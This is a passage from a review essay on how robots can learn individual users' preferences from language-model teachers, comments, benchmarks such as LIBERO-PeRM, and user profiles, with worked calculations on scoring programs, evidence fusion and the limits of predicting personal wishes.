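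In TidyBot, by contrast, a summary raised accuracy by 13 points, but each TidyBot scenario has one fixed rule, and all the examples are relevant to that rule. In the simulated homes, the right rule depends on a condition that the robot never observes directly, and the model has to select what to keep before it's clear what will matter. A robot could keep both the rule, for new objects, and the sightings, for situations that return. Storage isn't an obstacle, because the sightings took up less than 75 KB a day.

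These experiments test where objects are, which may not be where anyone wants them. An ill person, for example, might want the glass back in the kitchen. A robot that follows preferences still needs to remember similar exceptions, such as leaving the dishes until morning when the baby is asleep. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) also reports that language-model agents could recall simple facts about a user's objects but struggled with multi-step routines and with tasks that required combining memories.

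### Homes whose members disagree

All of these methods treat a household as having one set of preferences. Suppose one partner sorts clothes by colour and the other by type, and the robot sees black socks in the closet on Monday and in the drawer on Tuesday. If the examples don't record who put the socks there, the person's identity is hidden context, as it was for the pooled reward models, and the language model might wrongly infer that the location depends on the day of the week.

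Recording who placed what would solve part of the problem. The robot could put away each partner's clothes according to that partner's rule, provided it can recognise whose clothes they are. Shared things such as mugs and saucepans would still need one place.

Research on robots has mostly considered single users, according to Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*. Their own method represents each option and each reason as an argument with a starting strength between 0 and 1. Reasons support or attack options. If $E$ is the total strength of an option's supporters minus that of its attackers, and $\tau$ is its starting strength, its final strength is

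$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E > 0 \\[2ex] \tau - \tau\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose one resident wants the mugs on a low shelf because they use a wheelchair, and this reason has strength 0.8. The other wants them in a high cupboard, away from a toddler, and this reason has strength 0.6. Each reason supports one option and attacks the other, and both options start at 0.5. The low shelf ends at 0.52 and the high cupboard at 0.48. If the robot then observes that the toddler is away for the week, and the second reason falls to 0.2, the low shelf ends at 0.63 and the high cupboard at 0.37.

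The residents can see which reasons decided the matter, which is harder with a neural network. But the result depends on the starting strengths, which someone has to set. If the toddler's safety had a strength of 0.9, the result would be the high cupboard. Civit and colleagues demonstrated the method on a robot mediating between a caregiver and a care recipient during a frailty assessment, and showed how changing the starting strengths changed the outcome. The demonstration shows that the method can reach a decision, but not that both people would accept it.

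A simpler solution is for the robot to follow one person's preferences. In *COMMET* (2025), GPT-4o (2024) receives five past cases of a user's choices, each with an image, and predicts what that user would want when another person is in the way or gives the robot a different command. The other person's wishes therefore count only as much as the user would want them to. That may be acceptable when a guest interrupts the vacuuming, but it is much less so when the user is a caregiver and the other person receives the care.

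A robot's actions may affect people other than the one giving it orders. *RobotValues* (2026), a benchmark for household robots in situations where people's values conflict, defines a stakeholder as anyone the robot's immediate decision materially affects. A teacher could learn the rule "mugs go in the high cupboard" from whoever unloads the dishwasher and score perfectly on that person's examples, yet leave another stakeholder, a resident who uses a wheelchair, unable to reach a mug.

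## Does telling the teacher what the user wants close the gap?

Many individual preferences fit into one sentence, though some households would need dozens to list their rules. A diner can say "move slowly when feeding me", and a program can add those words to the teacher's prompt. The teacher can then favour slow attempts for this diner and fast attempts for another, so its labels can suit people whose tastes differ from the majority's.

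Before the spoon slows down, though, programs have to convert the user's words into a measurement, a label, a reward and finally a movement, and each conversion can lose part of what the user asked for.

### From a sentence to a moving spoon

The conversions are easiest to inspect in PrefCLM (Wang and colleagues, submitted in 2024 and published in 2025), because its teachers write their criteria as code. The teachers are language models, usually GPT-4o (2024), and receive no images. Each one reads a description of the task, a list of the quantities the simulator records, and the user's wish, such as "I prefer the robot to move slowly and cautiously when feeding me". It then writes a program that can score any attempt.

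The language model first has to choose a quantity to represent "slowly", such as the spoon's average speed, its top speed or its speed in the last few centimetres. A diner who worries about their teeth cares most about the last of these. The quantity GPT-4o chooses can match the word only loosely. In one of its published programs, for pressing a button, the smoothness score rises as the joints move more slowly, so a slow, jerky movement would count as smooth. The same program compares the robot's force with an "ideal" value labelled as a placeholder in a code comment, although the prompt included an instruction to avoid placeholders.

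The program also needs a threshold or a scale. Suppose it awards points for pace only below 10 cm per second. Attempts at 15 and 25 cm per second would both score zero on pace, although the diner would clearly prefer the slower one. A sliding scale avoids this, but the language model still has to guess where "slow" begins for this person.

Then pace has to compete with everything else. The published example of a feeding program gives up to 30 points for bringing the spoon close to the mouth, 25 for low contact force, 20 for smoothness and 15 for keeping the spoon's angle steady. None of these measures pace directly. If the spoon stops at its closest point, the scores for smoothness and closeness are

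$$S_{\text{smooth}} = 20\,e^{-0.1\,\bar{j}} \qquad S_{\text{close}} = 30\,e^{-5d}$$

where $\bar{j}$ is the average jerk in m/s³ and $d$ is the remaining distance to the mouth in metres. For an ideally smooth movement of 40 cm, the average jerk is about 1.2 m/s³ if it takes two seconds and 0.14 if it takes four. The slower attempt therefore gains only 1.9 points for smoothness. If it also stops 5 cm from the mouth while the brisk attempt stops 2 cm away, the brisk attempt gains 3.8 points for closeness and wins. A diner's request for a slow spoon would reverse that label only if the language model added a criterion for pace and made it worth about 2 points or more.

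The label records which attempt won, but not by how much. If pace is worth only 3 points, it decides only the close comparisons, and the reward model has to learn the diner's wish from those. PrefCLM's reward model at least receives states and actions, so it has the information to learn about speed.

Even a correct reward can't make the robot do something its training setup rules out. According to its description, the simulated feeding task allows four seconds per attempt, so a diner who wants the spoon to take six seconds can't get that in training, however accurate the labels are. The policy also learns mostly in simulation, and a movement that is gentle there may be less gentle on a real arm.

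PrefCLM lets the diner correct some of these losses. After some training, the diner tries the arm and might say that its path is too direct and they would prefer a curve. Each language model then revises its own program. One might add a measure of curvature. Another might put more weight on smoothness or let the spoon tilt further, though neither change necessarily produces a curve. The revised programs rescore all the stored attempts, and the system retrains the reward model on the new labels. A single sentence can therefore change thousands of labels, far more than the diner could redo by hand.

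### Combining ten scoring programs

A single program may leave out something important, so PrefCLM normally uses ten. It combines their scores with Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of pooling evidence that lets each source leave part of its belief undecided. If a program gives the slow attempt a score of $\rho_s$ and the fast one $\rho_f$, its beliefs are

$$\hat\rho_s = \frac{\rho_s}{\rho_s + \rho_f} \qquad m(\text{undecided}) = 0.3\,\bigl(1 - |\hat\rho_s - \hat\rho_f|\bigr) \qquad m(\text{slow}) = \hat\rho_s\,\bigl(1 - m(\text{undecided})\bigr)$$

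and the rest of its belief goes to "fast". Suppose that program A includes a criterion for pace, while programs B and C don't and slightly favour the fast attempt.

| Source | Scores (slow, fast) | Belief in slow | Belief in fast | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 80, 20 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Program B | 45, 55 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Program C | 45, 55 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| A and B combined | | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
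| All three combined | | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

To combine A and B, the system multiplies each of A's beliefs by each of B's. The products in which both programs favour "slow", or one favours it and the other is undecided, add up to 0.46. The same sum for "fast" is 0.17, and 0.03 stays undecided. The remaining 0.34 comes from products in which one program favours slow and the other fast. The system discards that part and scales up the rest to total 1.

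With all three programs, the label is "slow", although a majority vote would have been "fast" by two to one. This method is useful when one program detects something that the others miss. In Wang and colleagues' button-pressing task, policies trained on labels from ten programs had a final success rate of 74.8% with this method and 57.9% with majority votes. The rate with a single program was 38.4%. These figures measure task success, so they don't show that the method also better captures what users want.

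The method can also wrongly treat a program's arbitrary scoring scale as a sign of low confidence. If program A added 200 points to every attempt, its scores would be 280 and 220. It would still score the slow attempt 60 points higher, but the combined label would switch to "fast". If all ten programs scored smoothness instead of slowness, combining them would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong criterion.

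### What ten diners thought

The ten volunteers who tried the feeding arm for Wang and colleagues were staff and students, with an average age of 24.5. The arm started with a policy that could bring the spoon near the mouth. That policy's benchmark reward penalised high speed, spills and strong contact forces, so it already reflected several shared standards.

Each participant described how they wanted the arm to feed them. The system trained the policy on the resulting labels for about two hours, then the participant tried the arm and commented. This happened three times, with another two hours of training after each comment. A rival method, PrefEVO, went through the same rounds. It uses one language model and searches for the best version of its program.

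At the end, participants tried the original policy and both personalised ones three times each, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated both personalised policies as more satisfying than the original. PrefCLM also scored significantly higher than PrefEVO on satisfaction and on how personal the behaviour felt.

This is encouraging evidence that ordinary comments can improve a robot's manner. But the study didn't include a policy that received the same extra training without the diner's words, so some of the gain over the original policy may come from the training itself. The study also can't separate the effect of the first description from that of the later comments. Nobody trained a policy on the diners' own labels, so the results don't show how closely PrefCLM's labels match what the diners would have chosen. The outcome was measured by ratings, which don't show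 whether the spoon slowed down for diners who asked.

A VLM teacher would also have to judge from images instead of exact positions and forces. The models in the path-selection study often misread images, even though the prompt stated what the user wanted.

### Turning comments into rules

Two hours is a long time to wait for training after every comment. Two systems from 2026 avoid the wait by turning comments into rules for the robot's existing settings.

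Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, designed theirs for people with paralysis. Ten adults watched videos of a mobile robot fetching objects in a kitchen and bringing them to a user. They expressed their preferences about its speed, its distance and how often it should announce what it was doing. Each person did this in three ways, in varying order:

- A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
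- Free comments, spoken or typed, took 6 minutes 16 seconds and ranged from 4 to 226 words.
- Comparing pairs of settings would have required 153 choices. Participants made about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes, so the full set would have taken nearly two hours.

Participants rated commenting as less demanding than comparing on every measure of workload. Its advantage over the questionnaire is less clear. Participants rated commenting as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, but their average scores for overall effort and frustration were slightly higher. Shankar and colleagues attribute the higher scores to one participant who had just finished the tiring comparisons.

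The same words can reflect different needs. Someone who says "that scared me, it's too fast!" may want a slower robot or only a warning before it moves. So Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) first sorts the comment and the person's clinical background into categories that occupational therapists use. It then writes rules with reasons, such as keeping a medium distance by default but a large one when approaching from the side, because that approach made the person uncomfortable. Finally, it turns the rules into decision trees of yes-or-no questions, one tree for each setting.

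Two experts checked 42 rules and found that the trees converted from them followed all of them. The system also makes ten versions of a tree and has GPT-5.1 (2025) choose the one with the fewest structural faults, such as a question that tests two things at once. But this check doesn't cover the tree's content, so a well-formed tree could still send the robot quickly towards someone who had asked it to be slow.

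The participants and three occupational therapists checked the content of the final rules and rated them favourably, but no robot carried the rules out. The researchers also didn't compare the rules with the settings people had chosen in the questionnaire. A questionnaire may be enough for three settings with a few levels each. Shankar and colleagues reply that someone has to write new questions for every new ability, whereas a person can comment on anything they notice.

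The navigation system in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) was tested on a moving robot. A VLM describes the room, while a language model keeps a list of the user's rules. Another language model turns the rules that apply in that room into four numbers between 0 and 1, which set the importance of a short route, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. The robot's policy takes these numbers as input, so it doesn't need retraining when the user has a new wish.

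The researchers wrote their own answers for 27 scenes and compared the models' numbers with them. The average error was 0.10 for Mistral Large 2.1 (2024), 0.14 for GPT-4o (2024) and 0.44 for Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024). Gemini's average error on distance from people was 0.81. Most of the scale runs from ignoring a wish to giving it full weight, so an error that large nearly reverses the request. Every model had access to the user's words, so the differences come from how well each model converted those words into numbers.

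In a separate test, 24 people stated their wishes for several rooms and rated the resulting rules. They rated the rules' interpretability at an average of 6.35 out of 7 for Mistral and 6.08 for GPT-4o. The robot never acted on these participants' wishes, so the ratings show only that people approved of the wording.

The researchers tested the robot with requests of their own, five times per condition, and the requests changed how it moved. In an office, a request to stay farther from people raised the average distance from 1.01 to 1.25 metres, and a request to move more slowly near people cut the average speed from 0.23 to 0.09 metres per second.

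A criterion can fail to capture what the user wants, as a result from a home kitchen shows. When the researchers prioritised "efficiency", the robot's route shortened from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but its average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. By these averages, the trip went from about 14 seconds to about 33. Someone who asked for efficiency because they were in a hurry would have been worse off. The robot also stayed further from people in these runs, so other numbers probably changed along with the one for efficiency.

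The system can also fail by missing the objects a rule refers to. In 70 test images, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the VLM the researchers chose, named the right type of room 98.6% of the time but found only 53.6% of the objects. A rule about keeping away from glass bottles has no effect if the VLM misses the bottles. Describing the scene, updating the rules and producing the numbers took about 19 seconds in total. That's fast enough for a lasting preference, but too slow to respond when someone says "too close!" as the robot passes.

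### Doing the task but not the wish

Newer robot policies can take the user's words directly. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, so a user can simply add a wish to the instruction. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, tested whether such policies comply. Their benchmark has 312 tasks for a simulated arm, with and without preferences, and 37 different preferences of three types:

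- Eight motion preferences concern the path or pace, such as slowing down or keeping away from the stove.
- Fourteen skill preferences concern how to do one step, such as picking up a mug by its handle.
- Fifteen preferences concern which object or place to choose, such as red objects, or the upper drawer for food. The benchmark calls these "user profiles", but the prompt states the wish outright.

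Li and colleagues measure success and preference satisfaction separately. Each attempt $n$ gets a satisfaction level $d_n$ of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, which counts only if the robot completes the task:

$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (\text{success}_n \times d_n)$$

The strongest policy, π0.5 (2025), was not trained on these preferences at first. When its instruction included a motion preference, it completed the task in 97.5% of trials but scored only 24.4% for satisfaction. With skill preferences, it succeeded every time and scored 25.0%. It would get these scores if every successful attempt earned the lowest satisfaction level above zero, which suggests that it did the task in much the same way whatever the user asked for, rather than obeying one request in four. None of the six policies tested scored above 28% on motion preferences.

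Li and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations that followed the preferences. The table gives its satisfaction scores.

| Type of preference | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, in a new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 24.4% | 85.4% | 43.4% |
| Skill | 25.0% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Choice of object or place | 19.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |

The policy could learn to follow these wishes in familiar scenes, but in new layouts it mostly failed at the task itself. With skill preferences, its satisfaction score in new layouts fell almost to its level before fine-tuning, but for a different reason. Before fine-tuning, the policy always did the task and disregarded the wish. Afterwards, it completed only 28.6% of tasks in new layouts, but it nearly always followed the wish when it completed one.

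Indirect wording was harder as well. Instead of telling the robot to hold a mug by its handle, the user might say that the mug has just come out of the microwave. The fine-tuned policy's satisfaction score on such prompts was 42.6%. When the researchers mixed ordinary tasks into its training, that score rose to 70.1%, but its score on plainly stated motion preferences fell from 85.4% to 66.1%.

Combined and conflicting preferences caused more trouble. After learning two preferences separately, a policy satisfied both at once only 25% of the time. When two preferences contradicted each other, satisfaction fell from 63.4% to 47.8%, even though the scoring counted only the preference the robot followed better. When a preference contradicted the task, the robot did the task in 33.3% of trials, followed the preference in 29.2% and did neither in 37.5%. A person would probably have asked which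 mattered more, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a robot asks for clarification when it should.

LIBERO-PeRM tests policies, so a low score doesn't measure how well a VLM teacher would label the same attempts. It does show that a policy can fail to follow a preference the user has stated clearly. The fine-tuning results are somewhat encouraging for teachers, since a policy can learn a preference when its training consistently reflects it. But this training used demonstrations made for each preference, with more than 100 trajectories per task on average, and labels from a VLM would be noisier.

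The benchmark's checks use both VLMs and ordinary programs. Li and colleagues used VLMs to judge visible details, such as where the gripper touched an object. They told the VLMs not to infer speed, acceleration, smoothness or height above the table from images, and calculated those from the recorded movement instead. The designer of a VLM teacher could divide the work the same way.

### Can people simply say what they want?

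Even if engineers fix the conversions, stating a preference will be enough only if users know what they want, remember to mention it and keep wanting it.

Driving is a good test of the first assumption because people have years of experience with it. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students driving in a simulator. At a later session, the students rode as passengers while the simulated car drove in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks so that people wouldn't recognise their own driving.

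The students tended to prefer a more defensive driving style than their own. They also tended to prefer whichever style they believed was theirs, but that belief had little correlation with how they actually drove. So a passenger who tells a car to "drive the way I do" may dislike the result. Similarly, the volunteers in Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera's study of household motions wanted a robot to move much more smoothly than they had.

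However, if people want the car to drive the way they think they drive, their description of themselves may be a better guide than a recording of their driving. A student who says "I'm careful, so drive carefully" could be mistaken about their own driving and still know what kind of ride they want. The main risk is a wish that refers to something the person has misjudged. Requests about the ride itself, such as "leave more room before you brake", avoid that problem.

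Fifteen students in a simulator are a small sample, but later work found a similar pattern. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, participants often misclassified their own driving style. Most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, and only some preferred a style like their own. *MAVERIC* (2023) addresses such findings by learning a person's driving style and then making the car more or less aggressive relative to it. The person's own style then serves as a baseline for a word like "gentler", whereas a robot that knows nothing about the speaker has no baseline for "slow".

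People also leave things out. One comment in the paralysis study had only four words, and the system had to fill in the remaining settings for each stage of the task. Basu and colleagues found that preferences depended on the driving situation, so even a complete answer about motorways may not cover left turns. Some preferences also depend on each other. Shankar and colleagues describe a user who likes fast robots and silent robots but strongly dislikes a robot that is both, because it is startling. Someone who lists their preferences one at a time could easily fail to mention this.

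*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* partly solves the problem of vague words. Annotators name their own axes of preference and say which of two attempts is better on each, and the reward model receives the axis name along with the attempt. The comparisons show what a person means by "gentle", so a language model doesn't have to infer a threshold from the word alone. But the person has to do more work than someone who only comments, and can still overlook a quality that matters.

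Users' wishes also change. The therapists in the paralysis study pointed out that the system wouldn't make fewer announcements as a user grew comfortable unless the user asked. The navigation system can delete an old rule when a new wish contradicts it. That works if the person has changed their mind, but if they said "keep well back" while carrying hot soup and "come closer" the next day, both wishes may still be valid, each in its own situation. Sethuraman and colleagues suggest asking the user in such cases instead of letting the language model decide.

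Stated wishes could still help, as a rough calculation shows. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 diners prefer a slow spoon, so a generic teacher can suit at most 70. Suppose 80% of diners mention pace in advance, 90% of those describe what they really like, and the teacher interprets the words correctly 95% of the time. If it chooses "slow" for the diners who don't mention pace, it would suit about 83 in total. But if acting on stated wishes suited fewer than 70% of the diners who gave them, choosing "slow" for everyone would work better.

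Comments may work better than advance descriptions because only dissatisfied people need to make them. If the arm starts slow and 80% of the 30 dissatisfied diners complain, a teacher that is right 95% of the time would suit about 93 diners in total. These percentages are made up, and the calculation assumes that nobody complains by mistake. PrefCLM's rounds of feedback and the paralysis system both use this approach, since people respond to behaviour they have just seen.

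The calculation assumes that dissatisfied diners can complain. Shankar and colleagues tested only people who could speak or type. They warn that people with more severe paralysis often rely on slow or error-prone communication devices, and that input errors could carry through to the rules. Someone who needs a feeding arm may struggle to say even five words about the spoon, particularly while eating.

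## Does a profile of the user let the teacher predict what that person wants?

If a diner can't easily describe how the robot should move the spoon, a care home, a relative or an old questionnaire could still supply her age, diagnosis, personality scores and opinions on many other subjects. A program can add this user profile to the VLM teacher's prompt. The teacher then has to infer the pace she would like, which the profile doesn't mention.

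Most of the direct evidence on whether a profile predicts a person's preferences comes from text and surveys, not robots. In LIBERO-PeRM, the prompt states every preference, and Li and colleagues left out inference from a user's history. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) is closer to the question. It gives a VLM a participant's basic details, personality scores, experience with robots and trust in them, along with a description and an image of a situation. The model must pick the action this participant would prefer, rather than simply the most useful one. This tests whether the model can infer what a robot should do, but a feeding arm also has to act in the way the person prefers.

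Text experiments are still informative because they take perception out of the task. If a model can't tell from a profile which of two written answers someone would choose, switching to video won't make the inference easier. Success on text would prove less, since the teacher would still have to recognise the relevant behaviour in the video.

### Guessing a stranger's choice

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran an early test in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* They gave GPT-4 (2023) a description of a real person and two responses to a question, asked which response that person would prefer, and compared its answer with the person's actual preference. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 also rated its certainty from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted 80 or more as high confidence.

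| Source of the choices | GPT-4's agreement with the person | Share of answers with high confidence | Agreement on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 94.6% | 46% | 94% |
| PRISM (ratings of chatbot responses) | 72.8% | 12% | 90% |
| OpinionQA (American opinion surveys) | 63.5% | 16% | 80% |
| Responses to upsetting news articles | 59.1% | Under 1% | 4 of 4 |

The average is 72.5%, but it drops to 65% without the Reddit posts. In the Reddit set, one of the two responses openly reflects something in the profile. For example, if the profile mentions enjoying outdoor activities, one response might be about hiking and the other about watching films indoors. A model can choose correctly by matching words, much as a VLM teacher could if the profile included the diner's preferred pace.

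The profiles also contribute little to the PRISM score. According to the published counts, GPT-4 was right about 73% of the time whether it had the full profile or only the person's religion. Dong and colleagues think one of the two responses was often plainly better, so nearly anyone would have chosen it. On the opinion surveys, where people do disagree, the full profile raised accuracy from 59% to 63%.

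A VLM teacher could use its confidence to discard the labels it was unsure about. On the surveys, it would keep about one label in six, and 80% of those would be right. But a model may be confident because everyone would make the same choice. When GPT-4 was given only the person's religion, it was still highly confident about 92 of the PRISM choices and got 88% of those right. Keeping only the confident labels may therefore discard the ones that reflect individual preferences rather than shared standards.

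These errors could come from GPT-4 or from the profiles. Dong and colleagues gave 300 of the survey cases to human judges, three per case, and took the majority answer. The humans were right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 62.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers attribute the errors to what they call persona sparsity, meaning that a profile often contains nothing relevant to the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for instance, reveals little about what they like to drink. The human result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since people may also be poor at using the information a profile does contain.

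### The average, the person and the particular question

A more precise account needs a way to separate what a model predicts about everyone from what it predicts about one person. The earlier formula for ratings of robot manners wrote each rating as an average plus a departure from it. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, divide the departure further. In the same notation, person $i$'s answer to question $s$ is

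$$x_{is} = m_s + a_i + b_{is} + e_{is}$$

As before, $m_s$ is the average. The person effect $a_i$ is how much higher or lower this person generally answers. The person-by-item effect $b_{is}$ is the lasting difference particular to this person on this question, and $e_{is}$ is noise, which changes if someone asks again.

Suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how fast they want a robot to do each of three jobs. The table shows one diner's lasting preferences.

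| Job | Average wish | Her wish | Departure | Person effect | Person-by-item effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding her | 40 | 20 | −20 | −5 | −15 |
| Clearing the table | 60 | 65 | +5 | −5 | +10 |
| Fetching a book | 70 | 70 | 0 | −5 | +5 |

If she answers 23 for feeding on Monday, the extra 3 is noise. Her profile might describe a cautious woman of 78, from which a model could guess that she likes robots a little slower than most people do. A robot that subtracted 5 from every average would move the spoon at 35 instead of 40, which is closer to what she wants. But it would also clear the table and fetch the book more slowly than she wants, and the plain averages would have suited her better for those tasks. The −15 matters most for feeding, and it may come from a fear of choking that her age and personality scores don't reveal.

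To measure these parts, researchers need to ask the same people the same questions twice. The Twin-2K-500 survey did this, typically four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues took the answers that 2,057 of its participants gave to 49 of the questions, and compared them with predictions that GPT-4.1-mini (2025) had made from the participants' profiles.

| Part of the departure from the average | Share of the variance | How much of it the model recovered |
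|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item effect | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| Person effect | 6.4% | About a third |
| Noise | 38.8% | None, since no predictor can |

The two lasting parts add up to 61.2% of what the model missed, so most of it was not random. People's own earlier answers, which the model never received, recovered 58% of the person-by-item effect.

Ordinary accuracy scores hide this. On a scale where 100 is exact agreement, people repeating their own answers scored 81.63 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 72.65, or 89% of human consistency. Giving every participant the average answer of the others scored 75.56, or 93%, with no information about the person. The averages beat the language model in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, since calculating an average requires collecting human answers. But a robot manufacturer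 could ask a few hundred people how fast a spoon should move without much difficulty.

### What a fuller profile adds

If profiles fail because they contain too little detail, more detailed ones should help. Ahn and colleagues tested this on a second collection, the Megastudy, with 133 questions and 1,728 participants. They subtracted the average human answer from both the real answers and the predictions, then calculated the squared correlation between the two sets of differences. A score of 0% means the model can't tell people apart.

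More detailed profiles improved GPT-4.1's (2025) score, from 0.10% with an empty profile to 2.19% with demographic details and 4.44% with the full profile, which drew on earlier psychological measures, cognitive tests and economic choices. These scores are hard to interpret, so it helps to translate them into the choices a VLM teacher has to make.

Suppose the teacher only has to decide whether a diner wants a faster or a slower spoon than average. If the wishes and the predictions follow bell curves with a correlation of $r$, it will be right with probability

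$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| Information used | Variance explained | Right about "faster" or "slower" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty profile | 0.10% | 51% |
| Demographic details | 2.19% | 55% |
| Full profile | 4.44% | 57% |
| Same records, with a regression | 9.00% | 60% |

A teacher that predicted all the lasting effects perfectly, and so explained the full 61.2%, would be right about 79% of the time when judged against a single answer. On this calculation, the full profile gets the teacher about a quarter of the way from guessing to that limit.

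The regression in the last row shows that the language model left some information unused. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, an ordinary statistical model, to the records behind the profiles. For each question, it learned from some participants how the records relate to the answers, then predicted the answers of new people. It explained 9.00% of the variance in the Megastudy and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, where GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.28%. Unlike the language models, the regression learned from other people's answers to the same question, which gave it an advantage. Even so, it explained only about a quarter of the lasting variance in Twin-2K-500. So the language models use the records badly, but better use of the same records would probably still leave most of a person's wishes unexplained.

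A profile's relevance matters more than its length. In Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini's predictions accounted for 13.4 percentage points of person-by-item variance on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4 points on 29 questions outside the policy task. People had lasting opinions particular to them in both sets. The profiles may have contained more information relevant to policy, though Ahn and colleagues caution that their comparison can't separate missing information from a failure to use it. By the same reasoning, a note that the diner coughs on thin soup may help a feeding robot more than answers to fifty personality questions.

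Other models did no better in the Megastudy. GPT-5 (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), Gemini 3 Pro (2025) and a DeepSeek model explained between 2.19% and 3.44%. None is a 2026 model, and a newer one might extract as much from the records as the regression did.

Fine-tuning on human answers made the models worse at telling people apart. In the Megastudy, the person-by-item variance that GPT-4.1 recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points. In Twin-2K-500, the figure for GPT-4.1-mini fell from 5.67 to 0.52. The spread of GPT-4.1's predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the model matched answers to people less accurately. A developer who checked only whether a teacher gave different diners different speeds would therefore mistake this result for an improvement.

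In a third collection, a fine-tuned model explained 7.57% of the variance in the studies it was trained on but 0.73% in new ones, where an untuned GPT-4o-mini (2024) explained 1.77%. Similarly, a teacher fine-tuned on people's wishes about spoons might be no better than an untuned one at predicting how they want to be helped into a coat.

None of these surveys asked about robots, so their percentages may not apply to a feeding arm. The noise could be smaller. When people repeated the stop-distance tasks described earlier, their answers had correlations of 0.85 or more, compared with 0.61 in Twin-2K-500, although the repetitions came much closer together. The person effect could be larger if caution is a general trait that makes someone want a robot to be slow, distant and quiet. But the volunteers in Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera's study wanted different styles for different chores, which is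 consistent with a person-by-item effect. Researchers could find out by asking people to judge the same robot movements twice, a few weeks apart, and doing the same calculation.

### Swapping profiles between people

A teacher that reads a profile may give good labels for reasons unrelated to that person's preferences. Including a profile could make the model take into account that the robot is dealing with a person, or the two attempts could differ in ways that everyone cares about. Removing the profile is an imperfect check because it also shortens the prompt and changes its style.

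A better control is to swap profiles. The teacher labels the diner's trajectories once with the diner's profile and once with another diner's, and the researcher compares both sets with the labels the diner gave. Suppose the teacher's labels match the diner's 74% of the time with the right profile, 71% with someone else's and 70% with none. Then only 3 percentage points depend on whose profile it is. If the two profiles do equally well, the teacher isn't using anything personal, even if it explains its choices fluently.

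Ahn and colleagues ran a version of this test by reassigning the predictions instead of the profiles. They scored each Megastudy participant against predictions made for another participant in the same study, and repeated the shuffle 10,000 times. The explained variance fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. The profiles therefore gave GPT-4.1 a little information about the individuals.

Shuffling predictions between people takes almost no computation, and it works for surveys because many people answer the same questions. But each diner may have tried a different set of robot movements, so there may be no prediction for another diner on the same pair of movements. In that case, the researcher has to swap the profile in the prompt and run the teacher again.

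### Simulated users beside real ones

The most direct comparison between a person and a model acting as that person comes from a chatbot study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. The researchers ran the same experiment with GPT-4o (2024) playing each participant. Its prompt contained a profile of the person, made up of demographic details and a description of their values, as well as a few sentences they had written about how they wanted an AI system to behave.

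In one version, GPT-4o read the person's actual conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models. The table gives the share of trials in which it chose the same favourite as the person.

| Source of the ranking | Same favourite as the person |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
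| The person's own ratings of the same conversations | 68.8% |

The last row shows how consistent people's ratings of the models were with their own rankings. GPT-4o did better than chance but fell far short of that level of consistency.

The teacher's predictions looked excellent for the group as a whole, where the predicted popularity of the four models had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the human result. A high correlation is fairly easy to get with only four models, and in one version GPT-4o reversed the two most popular. Still, the contrast with the predictions for individuals is what one would expect from the survey results. Simulated diners might help a company find out which of four feeding policies most people like, but it couldn't use them to choose a policy for one diner.

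Part of the error came from the order of presentation. The researchers shuffled the four models in every trial, so the favourite should have appeared in each position about a quarter of the time. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model highest 44.9% of the time and the last model highest 7.2% of the time. When it read the human conversations, those figures were 33.8% and 15.0%. Humans ranked the model in each position highest between 23% and 29% of the time. A VLM teacher with this bias would often prefer whichever attempt it saw first. Its designer can reduce the effect by showing each pair in both orders and discarding the labels that change.

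The simulated users also resembled one another much more than the real ones did. They tended to choose familiar subjects such as remote work and to repeat details from their profiles, and their conversations about emotional wellbeing were especially alike. Kirk and colleagues call their method common but fairly naive, and note that newer simulators use training and much longer profiles.

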